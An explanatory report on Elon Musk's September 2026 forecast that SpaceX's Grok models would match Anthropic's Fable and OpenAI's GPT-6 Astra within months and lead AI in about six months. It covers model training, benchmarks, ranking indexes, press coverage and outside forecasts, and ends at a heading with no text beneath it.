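# Elon Musk's September 2026 prediction that SpaceX will lead OpenAI and Anthropic in AI within six months

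## Which companies and AI models is the prediction about?

On 24 September 2026, Elon Musk, chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX, posted a forecast about AI on X, the social network that SpaceX also owns. He wrote that he was cautiously optimistic that SpaceX would have an AI model of the same class as Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's GPT-6 within two to three months. He added that SpaceX would take first place in about six months if its progress kept accelerating. SpaceX's models are called Grok. A month before the post, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* described OpenAI and Anthropic as the dominant companies in AI, and SpaceX as recovering from a long period in the second tier.

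### How a rocket company came to make AI models

SpaceX acquired its AI division from xAI, another of Musk's companies. Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and announced it publicly that July, when it had twelve staff, including Musk, and no product. Most of them had worked at Google or its AI laboratory, DeepMind, according to *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023). Musk said at the launch that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI and that its purpose was to understand the universe. xAI released the first version of Grok, a chatbot built into X, in November 2023. In March 2025 xAI bought the company that runs X, so X came to SpaceX along with xAI.

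SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026 and paid in shares. The figure in the headline of *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) is the value of the combined company, not the price of xAI: $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI. *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026) reported that Musk's stated aim was to build data centres in space. According to a summary by Pulse 2.0 (2026), SpaceX argued that AI on the ground depends on very large buildings that need a great deal of power and cooling.

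In June SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) described an offering of about 555.6 million new shares at an expected price of $135 each, or roughly $75 billion in total. The shares trade on Nasdaq under the symbol SPCX, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) called the listing the largest on record. Since then, anything Musk says about Grok's future is also a statement by the head of a listed company about its business.

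On 6 July the AI division announced on X that its name was now SpaceXAI, and it still had that name when Musk made the prediction. On 4 October he said the name would change to SpaceXSI, because President Donald Trump wanted people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026; Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026).

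SpaceXAI released three Grok models in the eleven weeks before the prediction. Grok 4.5, released on 8 July, was the first since the listing. Axios' *Scoop* noted that SpaceXAI was pitching it more as a tool for coding and office work than as a consumer chatbot. SpaceXAI trained it jointly with Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX was then buying. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September, three days before Musk's post.

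### OpenAI, Anthropic and the two models Musk named

Musk co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. He left its board a few years later and has criticised the company ever since. OpenAI became widely known in late 2022 through its chatbot, ChatGPT. Former OpenAI researchers, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its models are all named Claude.

The "GPT-6" in Musk's post is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and to paying customers over the following days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". The model is best known for computer use, which means it operates ordinary programs itself, where earlier chatbots told a person what to click. In one demonstration it formatted a legal contract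 and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

Astra also drew attention for mathematics and hacking. Mathematicians had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 240 apart. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model helped lower that bound to 186. Astra was also the first model that OpenAI placed in its "critical" category for cybersecurity, which covers models that can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI restricted the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

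Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and said then that the model's lead over the company's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. As an example, it cited the payments company Stripe, which reported that Fable 5 had converted a 50-million-line codebase in one day. Stripe estimated that a whole team would have needed more than two months to do the same job by hand. Anthropic sells the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to vetted customers as Claude Mythos 5.

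Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the version on sale when Musk wrote, on 1 September, two days before Astra came out. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) listed improvements in coding and multi-step office tasks. Anthropic also loosened safeguards that had annoyed customers by diverting harmless questions to a weaker model, and it expected 85% fewer such interventions on medical and biological questions. Anthropic has since released a newer version, which its *Claude Fable 5.2* describes as the company's most capable generally available model for technical work.

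In September, Astra and Fable 5.1 both had a list price of $10 per million tokens (words or word fragments) that a customer sends in and $50 per million that the model writes. Grok 4.6 cost $2 and $6. A low price is weak evidence about a model's quality, because it can mean that the model is small and cheap to run or that its maker is willing to earn less to win customers.

### How companies make a frontier model

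A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at a given date, so a frontier model in September may no longer be one by the following March, even if it has not changed.

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and training is the process of finding good values for them. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more.

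The search begins with pretraining. Engineers start with random parameters and feed the model passages from an enormous collection of text, code and other data. At every point the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token, then shifts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of corrections, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token. Engineers call the result a base model, which continues text well but is clumsy at following instructions.

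Later training turns the base model into something people can use. One common step is supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers train the model on sample requests paired with ready-made answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader scores each attempt. The training algorithm then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Engineers don't have to write out the correct answer, but they do need a reliable way to recognise one. RL therefore suits programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the work.

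All of this uses up compute, the computing power that goes into training and running models. People count it in chips, in arithmetic operations, or in the gigawatts of electricity that a data centre draws. For pretraining there is a handy rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. One multiplication and one addition happen while the model makes its guess, and about four more operations happen while the algorithm works out the correction. (Many recent designs use only part of their parameters for any one token, and then only that part counts.) Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and reads 20 trillion tokens. Pretraining then takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip manages 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips finish in two weeks, while 10,000 need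 more than four and a half months. These round numbers are invented and leave out RL and failed experiments, but they show how a shortage of chips delays a model.

Companies publish only partial figures for the computation used in training. OpenAI said that Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) in Texas. SpaceXAI said that it had trained Grok 4.5 on "tens of thousands" of Nvidia's GB300 chips, as quoted in Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). A chip count gives only a rough idea of the total computation unless one also knows the type of chip and the length of the run.

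### Why a new version may or may not be a new model

A company that wants a better model can pretrain a new base model, usually because it wants more parameters or a different design. It then starts again from random numbers, pays for the whole run, and has to repeat the fine-tuning and RL afterwards. Or it can keep the existing parameters and train them further with more text, new kinds of data or more RL. This is cheaper and much quicker because the model keeps what it has already learned. But the model usually stays the same size and will probably keep its design's weaknesses.

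Version numbers don't reliably show whether a model is a new base or an older one trained further. Astra looks like a new base because it had a record training run and has a new major version number. Musk said in advance that Grok 4.7 would come from additional training on a large amount of SpaceX's own data, which sounds like the continuation of an older model. Grok 4.6 is harder to classify. It came a month after Grok 4.5, and SpaceXAI credited a longer training run, an AI-generated dataset meant to improve reasoning, and high-quality engineering data, followed by fine-tuning and RL. It is unclear from SiliconANGLE's account whether the longer run began from Grok 4.5's parameters.

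Whether a release comes from further training or from a larger base model matters a good deal for a six-month forecast. Further training of an existing model can produce a release every five or six weeks, which is about the pace SpaceXAI kept from July to September. A larger base model is ready only after a long training run succeeds, and a setback partway through can delay it by weeks.

### What a benchmark is

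Claims that one model matches or beats another rest mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. In SRE-Bench, one of the benchmarks OpenAI used for Astra, the model receives a program in the form a computer runs, without the readable source code its programmers wrote, and has to work out the program's core logic. Astra solved 88.0% of these tasks at the first attempt, and OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9%.

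The rules of a test affect the result. With four attempts per task, Astra's score on SRE-Bench rises to 99.2% and Sol's to 68.7%, which narrows the gap between them. Scores alone can also leave out differences in speed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for Sol at roughly 75 minutes. Companies also run many of these tests themselves and choose the settings. On one coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid needless files and complexity, and disclosed this in a footnote.

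Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach 100%. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, which leaves little room to distinguish the best model from the next best. Partly for this reason, many people prefer a combined score. In arguments about Grok, the one people cite most often is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When SpaceXAI used it for Grok 4.6, the index combined nine benchmarks in fields such as science, coding and financial services.

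### Main events, February to September 2026

- 2 February: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- June: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.
- 12 June: SpaceX lists its shares on the Nasdaq.
- 6 July: xAI takes the name SpaceXAI.
- 8 July: SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.5.
- 12 August: SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6.
- 14 August: SpaceX completes its purchase of Cursor.
- 1 September: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1.
- 3 September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
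- 21 September: SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.7.
- 24 September: Musk posts his prediction on X.

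## What exactly did Musk predict?

Musk made two forecasts in separate X posts on 24 September, and another user's taunt came between them. The fullest account is *马斯克：若保持强劲加速度，SpaceXAI约6个月后就能领跑* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix). Forbes Italia's *Musk sfida OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) links to both posts, and the ID numbers in those links encode posting times of about 15:54 and 16:32 UTC. That was around noon in Washington, where Musk was due at a White House dinner that evening.

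### The exchange, post by post

In the first post, Musk made a "cautiously optimistic" forecast of a model in the class of Fable or GPT-6. He didn't name the model or mention a test it would pass.

A user replied that it was all over for SpaceXAI because Anthropic and OpenAI would have something better in the same two to three months.

Musk replied that SpaceX would keep accelerating. He wrote that its AI effort was only three years old, compared with six years for Anthropic and ten for OpenAI, and that it would take first place in about six months if its second derivative (how fast its rate of improvement is changing) stayed strong. He added that once a model is far more intelligent than a class of tasks requires, further intelligence is pointless, and that putting a brain of Newton's calibre in a toaster would be absurd. He ended with "Hardware is hard", saying that getting huge amounts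 of computing power running quickly is very difficult and that SpaceX has been exceptionally good at it.

Musk replied with a bigger claim about a later date, and did not deny that his rivals would have something better by December. The forecast that made the news, first place in six months, was a retort to a heckler, written within 40 minutes of a more modest post that did not mention leading.

### Two claims with different deadlines

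Musk made two forecasts. The matching claim is that SpaceX will have a model in the class of Fable or GPT-6, and the leading claim is that SpaceX will be first.

| | Matching claim | Leading claim |
|---|---|---|
| What Musk forecast | A model of the class of Fable or GPT-6 | First place in AI |
| How he qualified it | "Cautiously optimistic" | Only if SpaceX's acceleration stays strong |
| Time he gave | Two to three months | About six months |
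| Deadline | 24 November to 24 December 2026 | About 24 March 2027 |

The matching claim refers to a class of model without a version number, and Anthropic keeps updating Fable. The exchange suggests that the target is Fable as it stood in September, because the user's taunt makes sense only if the target stays fixed while the rivals move on, and Musk answered without correcting that reading. "Fable" could also mean whatever Anthropic sells under that name when the deadline arrives, but the exchange gives less support to that reading.

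Musk had a similar exchange in June, soon after Fable 5 came out. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says that China will have a Fable 5-class AI model*, he guessed that a Chinese rival to Fable 5 would arrive "Probably Q1". Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, replied that it wouldn't take that long. They were discussing how many months it would take to match a particular model that people could already use.

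Read this way, Musk's claim about matching is a forecast of how long after a rival model's release SpaceX will catch up with it. Fable 5.1 and Astra were both about three weeks old when Musk wrote, so SpaceX would reach their level about 12 to 16 weeks after their release. If matching the original Fable 5 is enough, the lag is roughly five to seven months. A company could stay that far behind for years without ever being first.

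The top class can also change quickly. In July, when SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* reported that Musk considered Anthropic to be ahead with Mythos and Fable. OpenAI had not yet released Astra. Eleven weeks later, Musk named GPT-6 alongside Fable as the standard to reach, so SpaceX had two competitors to catch instead of one.

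The words "have" and "or" in the first post also leave room for argument. Musk wrote that SpaceX would "have" such a model, so an unreleased one could make the claim true, though nobody outside the company could check. But customers can buy both Fable and GPT-6, so the natural comparison is with a version of Grok that is also on sale. He also named Fable *or* GPT-6, so if the two turn out to be good at different things, equaling either one would be enough.

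"Cautiously optimistic" presumably means that Musk thought success more likely than failure. It could mean a 55% chance or an 85% chance. A miss in December would therefore count against his judgement, but less than if he had promised a model by a fixed date.

### What the condition does to the leading claim

The leading claim sounds more confident, because Musk wrote that SpaceX *will* take first place. But he attached a condition to it, and the condition may fail. A small calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose Musk was 80% sure that SpaceX would lead if its acceleration stayed strong, and thought the chance of strong acceleration was 50%. Suppose also that SpaceX had no hope of leading without it. His overall chance of first place would then be:

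0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

These numbers are invented, but they show that a person can sincerely write Musk's sentence and still think SpaceX probably won't lead.

The condition also makes the forecast hard to test, because Musk didn't say how to measure the second derivative or how large it must be to count as strong. If SpaceX is not first in late March, he can say that the acceleration weakened and the forecast never applied, and an outsider can't refute that without a measure agreed beforehand. The unconditional version, that SpaceX will lead by about 24 March 2027, is easier to judge, but it is a stronger claim than the one Musk wrote.

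The claim that SpaceX will lead by March is at least as doubtful as the claim that it will match Fable 5.1 and Astra by then. To lead, SpaceX would need a better model than any its rivals offer in March, and their models are very unlikely to be worse then than they were in September. SpaceX therefore can't lead without also reaching the level of Fable 5.1 and Astra. It could reach that level without leading, as the user on X expected.

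The reports differ somewhat in how they describe first place. Forbes Italia translated Musk as saying that SpaceX would reach pole position, the front spot on a motor-racing grid. 凤凰网 wrote of SpaceX establishing itself as the industry's leader. Musk doesn't say in either version whether he means the most capable model, the highest benchmark score or the most customers.

In May, Musk had also cited his AI company's youth and asked critics to wait three years and see where things stood, according to IBTimes UK's *xAI Is Half The Age Of Anthropic, OpenAI Is Four Times Older*. He didn't predict then that it would be first by 2029, so his September prediction doesn't strictly contradict what he said in May, but in about four months he had shortened his timetable from three years to six months.

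### What the headlines dropped

Most readers saw the prediction as a headline, and several headlines made stronger claims than Musk's posts. Forbes Italia's headline put "SpaceX can reach the top of AI in six months" (in Italian) in quotation marks after Musk's name. It left out the condition about the second derivative, which the article quotes.

*SpaceX собирается выпустить ИИ уровня GPT-6 и Claude Fable* (Jin, 2026), a report for the Russian technology site iXBT.com, leaves out more of what Musk said. According to its full headline, SpaceX is going to release an AI of the level of GPT-6 and Claude Fable in two to three months and lead the market in six. The headline omits Musk's caution and his condition, changes "have" to "release" and "or" to "and", and presents his personal forecast as a company plan. Leading the market is also different from having the best model, since a company can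 sell the most without making the best.

Jin's text restores the caution and a condition, but changes the condition. In Jin's paraphrase, SpaceX may lead if it maintains its current pace of progress. Musk's condition was that the acceleration stays strong, which means the pace has to keep rising.

The headline of InternetUA's *Ілон Маск назвав терміни виходу ШІ рівня GPT-6 і Claude Fable* (2026) says Musk has named the dates when an AI on the level of GPT-6 and Claude Fable will come out. But the article itself describes the dates as Musk's own forecast, not a confirmed launch schedule, and notes that the model's specifications and independent test results are not yet known. 凤凰网 kept both the condition and the word "about" in a headline no longer than the others, so lack of space doesn't fully explain the omissions.

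### Does the toaster argument support a claim to lead?

In his reply, Musk gave two reasons to expect SpaceX to improve quickly: its AI effort is young and still accelerating, and it is good at building hardware. His third argument, the toaster argument, is a reason to care less about who has the most intelligent model.

The argument is that if a job requires a certain level of ability, and every model above that level does it equally well, a sensible customer will pick the cheapest or fastest of those models.

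Prices from August show what this could be worth to SpaceX. The newsletter The Signal reported that Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index. For a million tokens of input, Grok cost $2, Sol $5 and Fable 5 $10. For a million tokens of output, the prices were $6, $30 and $50. If all three models use the same number of tokens, a job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens costs $3.20 with Grok, $11 with Sol and $20 with Fable. For a task that all three do well, a customer would save $16.80 by using Grok instead of Fable.

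Few jobs have such a clear threshold, though. A better model usually fails less often, and whether that is worth $16.80 depends on the cost of a failure. If it costs $50 to fix a failed job, Fable has to succeed on about 34 more jobs in every hundred than Grok to justify its higher price. If a failure costs $1,000, two more in every hundred are enough. So Musk's point holds well for sorting emails or summarising meetings, where mistakes cost little, but is much weaker for a bank's software.

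Some evidence suggests that many customers do think as Musk says. Axios reported in August that price was becoming a decisive advantage with many users, and quoted Sonali Basak, chief investment strategist at iCapital, as saying that a company can succeed without the best-performing and most expensive model. GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, added Grok 4.6 to its coding assistant Copilot two days after the model's release. But Basak was talking about success, which doesn't require leading the field, and Axios still placed the frontier laboratories ahead.

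If first place means having the most capable model, the toaster argument is a reason not to mind being second, and it doesn't support the claim that SpaceX will lead. It also implies that first place is worth less, because if surplus intelligence is worthless, so is the surplus intelligence of a SpaceX model that overtook Fable in March.

The argument also leaves out work for which no model is yet intelligent enough. OpenAI and Anthropic advertise their best models with such work, including new results in mathematics and the conversion of 50 million lines of code. Customers also set harder tasks as models improve. Once a model can reliably repair one function in a program, for example, they ask it to repair the whole program, which requires more intelligence.

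A more generous reading combines the toaster with the remark about hardware. If several companies have models that are good enough for most purposes, the winner may be the one that can run the most copies at the lowest price, and SpaceX's skill at building data centres would help it do that. InternetUA interpreted Musk in roughly this way and suggested that SpaceXAI might focus on speed and scale as well as test results. This forecast is coherent, but it is about the market for AI, where SpaceX's rivals can also compete. OpenAI already sold Sol for less than Anthropic charged for Fable.

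By first place, Musk probably meant having the best model, not being the cheapest or largest supplier. He was answering someone who had said that Anthropic and OpenAI would have something *better*, and his own first post had compared SpaceX with the class of their models. In May, Peter Diamandis, the executive chairman of the Xprize Foundation, which runs technology competitions, had argued that Musk should control the best hardware instead of running the best model, and pointed to the chipmaker Nvidia as the world's most valuable company. According to IBTimes UK, Musk replied that he would never give up trying to make xAI the best. If OpenAI or Anthropic has the stronger model in March 2027, his prediction will have failed, even if SpaceX has a good business as the cheapest or largest supplier.

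## How can anyone tell who leads in AI, and what odds did outsiders give SpaceX?

Musk probably meant that SpaceX would have the best model, but he didn't say how to judge that. Several organisations rank models, but their rankings can differ because they measure different things.

### The Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. When Musk made his prediction, Fable 5.1 and Astra shared first place on version 4.3, the current version, with 53 points. In that version, agent tasks were 30% of the score, general knowledge and document reading combined were 30%, and coding and science were 20% each. In agent tasks, a model uses software tools to do a job in many steps.

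On 27 October the company moved to version 5, which has nine tests. Artificial Analysis weights them as follows:

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Complete linked tasks from business projects that last several weeks | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office routines in simulated business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
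| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept the change | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Finish technical jobs by typing commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks by typing commands | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts (10%) and avoid making up answers (5%) | 15% |
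| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard academic questions | 10% |

In several of these tests, a single error can reduce a score to zero. A model scores zero on an AutomationBench-AA task if it breaks any of the task's restrictions, however much of the work it finishes, and a code change scores zero in FrontierCode if it fails any essential check. The index therefore favours reliable models over highly capable ones that make more errors.

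AA-Briefcase depends partly on opinion. Other AI models check each submission against a list of requirements and also compare pairs of submissions to pick the better one. The results become a rating like a chess player's, which Artificial Analysis converts into a score between 0 and 1:

score = (rating − 500) / 2000

A rating of 1,500 gives a score of 0.5, worth 7.5 of the test's 15 points, and every further 100 rating points add 0.75 to the model's total. Artificial Analysis uses several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges to limit favouritism, but none is a Grok model, and SpaceX could reasonably object to that if it lost narrowly.

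The choice of weights can also decide a close race. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's hallucination rate, roughly how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know the right one, was 51%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With a 5% weight, that improvement alone is worth about two points:

0.05 × (92 − 51) ≈ 2

Astra's total lead over Sol was six points. A customer who needs a model for coding, where tests catch many mistakes, might give this improvement much less weight than the index does.

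Artificial Analysis also changes its tests, and these changes altered Astra's standing in its first week on sale. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* quoted the first results, in which Astra performed about as well as Sol. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a science test that had become too easy and gave more weight to tests with private questions or answers, which companies can't train their models on. This put Astra four points ahead of Sol and second to Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis released version 4.3 within days, and on it Astra was six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1.

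Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Fable 5 scored 60 in July but 50 on version 4.3 in September because the later test was harder. For this reason, Raschka (2026) records the index version and date with every score in a gallery of language model designs. Anyone who checks Musk's forecasts should compare Grok with its rivals on a single version, ideally one that Artificial Analysis published before the Grok model came out.

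### Votes, combined scores and task length

Arena ranks models by popularity. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. As Arena's *FAQ* explains, the site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

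A computer searches for the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes, and a 10-point lead only about 51%.

Small leads on Arena, formerly LMArena, mean little. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes an example in which OpenAI's o3 is rated 1079 and a version of ChatGPT 1078. Both ratings have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the order could easily be wrong.

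Voters also tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. Arena offers a setting called style control, which estimates how much such features affect the votes and removes that effect from the ratings. But voters may not notice when a confident answer is wrong, a more basic problem that style control can't fix. This hardly matters for a joke or a travel plan, but few voters could judge a new proof in mathematics.

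The research group Epoch AI has a different way of combining benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time, from whichever scores are available. In a simple version, the expected score is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The index can compare models that took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests, so it can put old and new models on one scale. This largely avoids the problem with versions. Artificial Analysis launched its own index of this kind, the Progress Index, in October.

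Epoch AI's results also show that most companies lead only briefly. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, but the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. SpaceX might therefore take first place with one good release and lose it a few weeks later. Musk didn't say how long SpaceX would stay ahead, so a brief lead around 24 March would arguably fulfil his prediction.

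METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on many tasks, mostly in software, and have the model attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve of the model's success rate against the human time and find where it crosses 50%. If it crosses at eight hours, the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours. This result is easier to picture than an index score, but it doesn't mean that the model can work reliably for eight hours. The measure also becomes less precise as models improve, because timing the longest tasks requires paying experts to spend days on each one.

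### Price, speed and revenue

A company could also lead by selling the cheapest good model. SpaceX's list prices look promising, but the cost of a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses, which varies widely. Astra and Fable 5.1 had identical token prices in September, but an average Intelligence Index task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1, because Fable 5.1 generated nearly three times as many tokens.

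In August SpaceX had an advantage in cost per task, which Artificial Analysis (2026) measured at $0.84 for Grok 4.6. By November it had lost that advantage. According to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI*, an average task on version 5 cost $7.77 with Grok 4.7 at its highest effort setting, which makes the model reason longest. Astra cost $6.24 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27, and both scored about 20 points higher than Grok. Musk's toaster argument favours the cheapest model that is good enough, which on these figures was usually not SpaceX's model.

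The effort setting also affects speed. Grok 4.7 took about 24 minutes per task at its highest setting and 10 minutes at its lowest, where it scored four points lower. A ranking by speed would need to set a minimum quality, or a very fast model with useless answers would rank first.

SpaceX would find it harder to lead in revenue or popularity. Benzinga's *Elon Musk May Have a New AI Powerhouse on His Hands* (2026) put SpaceX's second-quarter revenue at $7.81 billion, up 92% from a year earlier. But that figure covers the whole company, including rockets and the Starlink satellite internet service, so it doesn't measure Grok's sales. At the end of August, McIntyre's *Musk Loses The AI Race* (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini were among the 25 most popular apps in Apple's App Store, and Grok was not.

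### How one model could pass and fail

Matching the models that led in September is much easier than taking the lead later, because newer models can overtake them. Astra and Fable 5.1 led the index when Musk made his prediction. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points and Astra was second with 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *AIの独立分析*. A Grok model that equalled Astra in November would therefore have matched a September leader without being first.

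Unreleased models also make it hard to tell who leads. Arena lists only generally available models, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). But Musk wrote that SpaceX would "have" a model, which could include an unreleased one, and Axios reported in August that the leading laboratories had stronger systems waiting, including some they considered too sensitive to release. If an unreleased Grok counts for SpaceX, its rivals' unreleased models must count too, and outsiders cannot compare them.

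Who leads also depends on whether first place on one test is enough. No model led all nine tests when version 5 came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the best result on Terminal-Bench 4.0 even though it was 12 points behind the leader overall. If first place on any one test counts, Musk's prediction was quite modest, because SpaceX was already close. In early September, before he made the prediction, its Grok 4.6 scored 66.7% on AutomationBench-AA, where Astra led with 68.5%.

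Suppose SpaceXAI puts a new Grok on sale on 15 December. On version 5 it scores 60 for knowledge work, 50 for coding, 62 for science and 56 for general ability. The four categories have equal weight, so its total is:

(60 + 50 + 62 + 56) / 4 = 57

Suppose also that the best rival on sale that day scores 62, and that the new Grok has the highest score on AutomationBench-AA and leads Arena by two rating points. All these numbers are invented except Astra's 57 in the table.

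| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| As good as Astra | Pass | Both score 57 |
| As good as the best model on sale | Fail | 57 against 62 |
| First in at least one test | Pass | Best on AutomationBench-AA |
| First on Arena | Pass | Ahead by two rating points, or about 50.3% of votes |
| Better than every model, released or not | Fail | A rival already on sale scores more |

The fairest test of the claim that SpaceX will match its rivals is to compare its models with Astra and Fable 5.1 as they were in September. The most natural test of the claim that it will lead is which model on sale around 24 March 2027 has the best overall score. A one-point lead would not be decisive, because a change of version can move a model's score by more than that.

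### What outsiders forecast

In March Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI, estimated that xAI and Meta were about seven months behind the leaders. Musk replied that xAI would catch up within the year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI to Match Rivals This Year, Then Leap Light-Years Ahead, Says Musk*. If SpaceX were still seven months behind, it would match Astra and Fable 5.1 in early April 2027, after both of Musk's deadlines. To match them by 24 December, it has to cut that lag to less than four months.

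By August the delay looked shorter, but it varied by rival. Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index about five weeks after Sol came out. Grok 4.6 was still slightly behind Fable 5, which was by then nine weeks old.

On 29 July, prices on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, implied about a 3% chance that xAI would have the best AI model at the end of 2026, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. A share in that outcome, which is close to what Musk predicted, cost 3 cents and would pay $1 if it happened and nothing if it didn't.

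Polymarket will decide which company is "best" by Arena's text ranking at noon in New York on 31 December, with style control off. If two companies tie on both rank and exact score, the one that comes first in the alphabet wins, so xAI would lose a tie with Google or OpenAI. Traders gave Google a 12% chance and OpenAI only 9%, although OpenAI's best model was then one point from the top of the Intelligence Index. They were betting on how Arena's voters would rank the models, so a low price for xAI didn't necessarily mean they thought Grok was weak at coding or science.

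The 3% is also a poor guide to Musk's chances. Traders set that price two weeks before Grok 4.6 came out and eight weeks before Musk's post, and the bet ends almost three months before his deadline for SpaceX to take the lead. Only about $29,700 had been traded on the xAI bet by late July. In June, Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* counted just 89 traders across all the companies.

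Orrery's *Will xAI have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?* should be worth more than the year-end bet, since xAI needs to lead only briefly at any time before the deadline. Orrery listed it at 51 cents, up 26 cents in a day, but the implied 51% chance is close to meaningless. Only about $13 had changed hands in that day, and the gap between what buyers offered and what sellers wanted was 84 cents.

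The most optimistic outsider was Gene Munster, managing partner of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management. On 13 August, the day after Grok 4.6 came out, he forecast that Grok would reach the top of the Artificial Analysis ranking by January. He expected Grok 4.7, with data from Cursor, and then Grok 5.0 in November to take it there. His forecast is bolder than Musk's because it has an earlier deadline and no condition about acceleration. It is also easier to check because he named the ranking.

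Munster cited Grok's rise from eighth place to fourth in about a month as part of his evidence. The leading models were so close together that Grok passed four of them by gaining only five points. The remaining places could be harder to win if the leaders kept releasing better models. Munster is also a professional investor, and Benzinga didn't say whether his firm owned SpaceX shares. If it did, the firm would benefit from the optimism he was encouraging, as Musk does.

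John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, was more cautious that week, telling Axios that he wouldn't say SpaceX and Meta had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. Belton is also a professional investor, so working in finance doesn't by itself explain Munster's enthusiasm.

McIntyre, the editor of the financial news site 24/7 Wall St., went much further and called Musk's AI dream "almost certainly a failure". He argued that few people or large businesses were using Grok, and that SpaceX was endangering its finances by putting $15.8 billion into AI in one quarter. These are good reasons for a shareholder to worry but weaker reasons to doubt that SpaceX could build the best model, since a company can overspend, attract few customers and still come first on a benchmark.

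## How far behind was Grok when Musk spoke?

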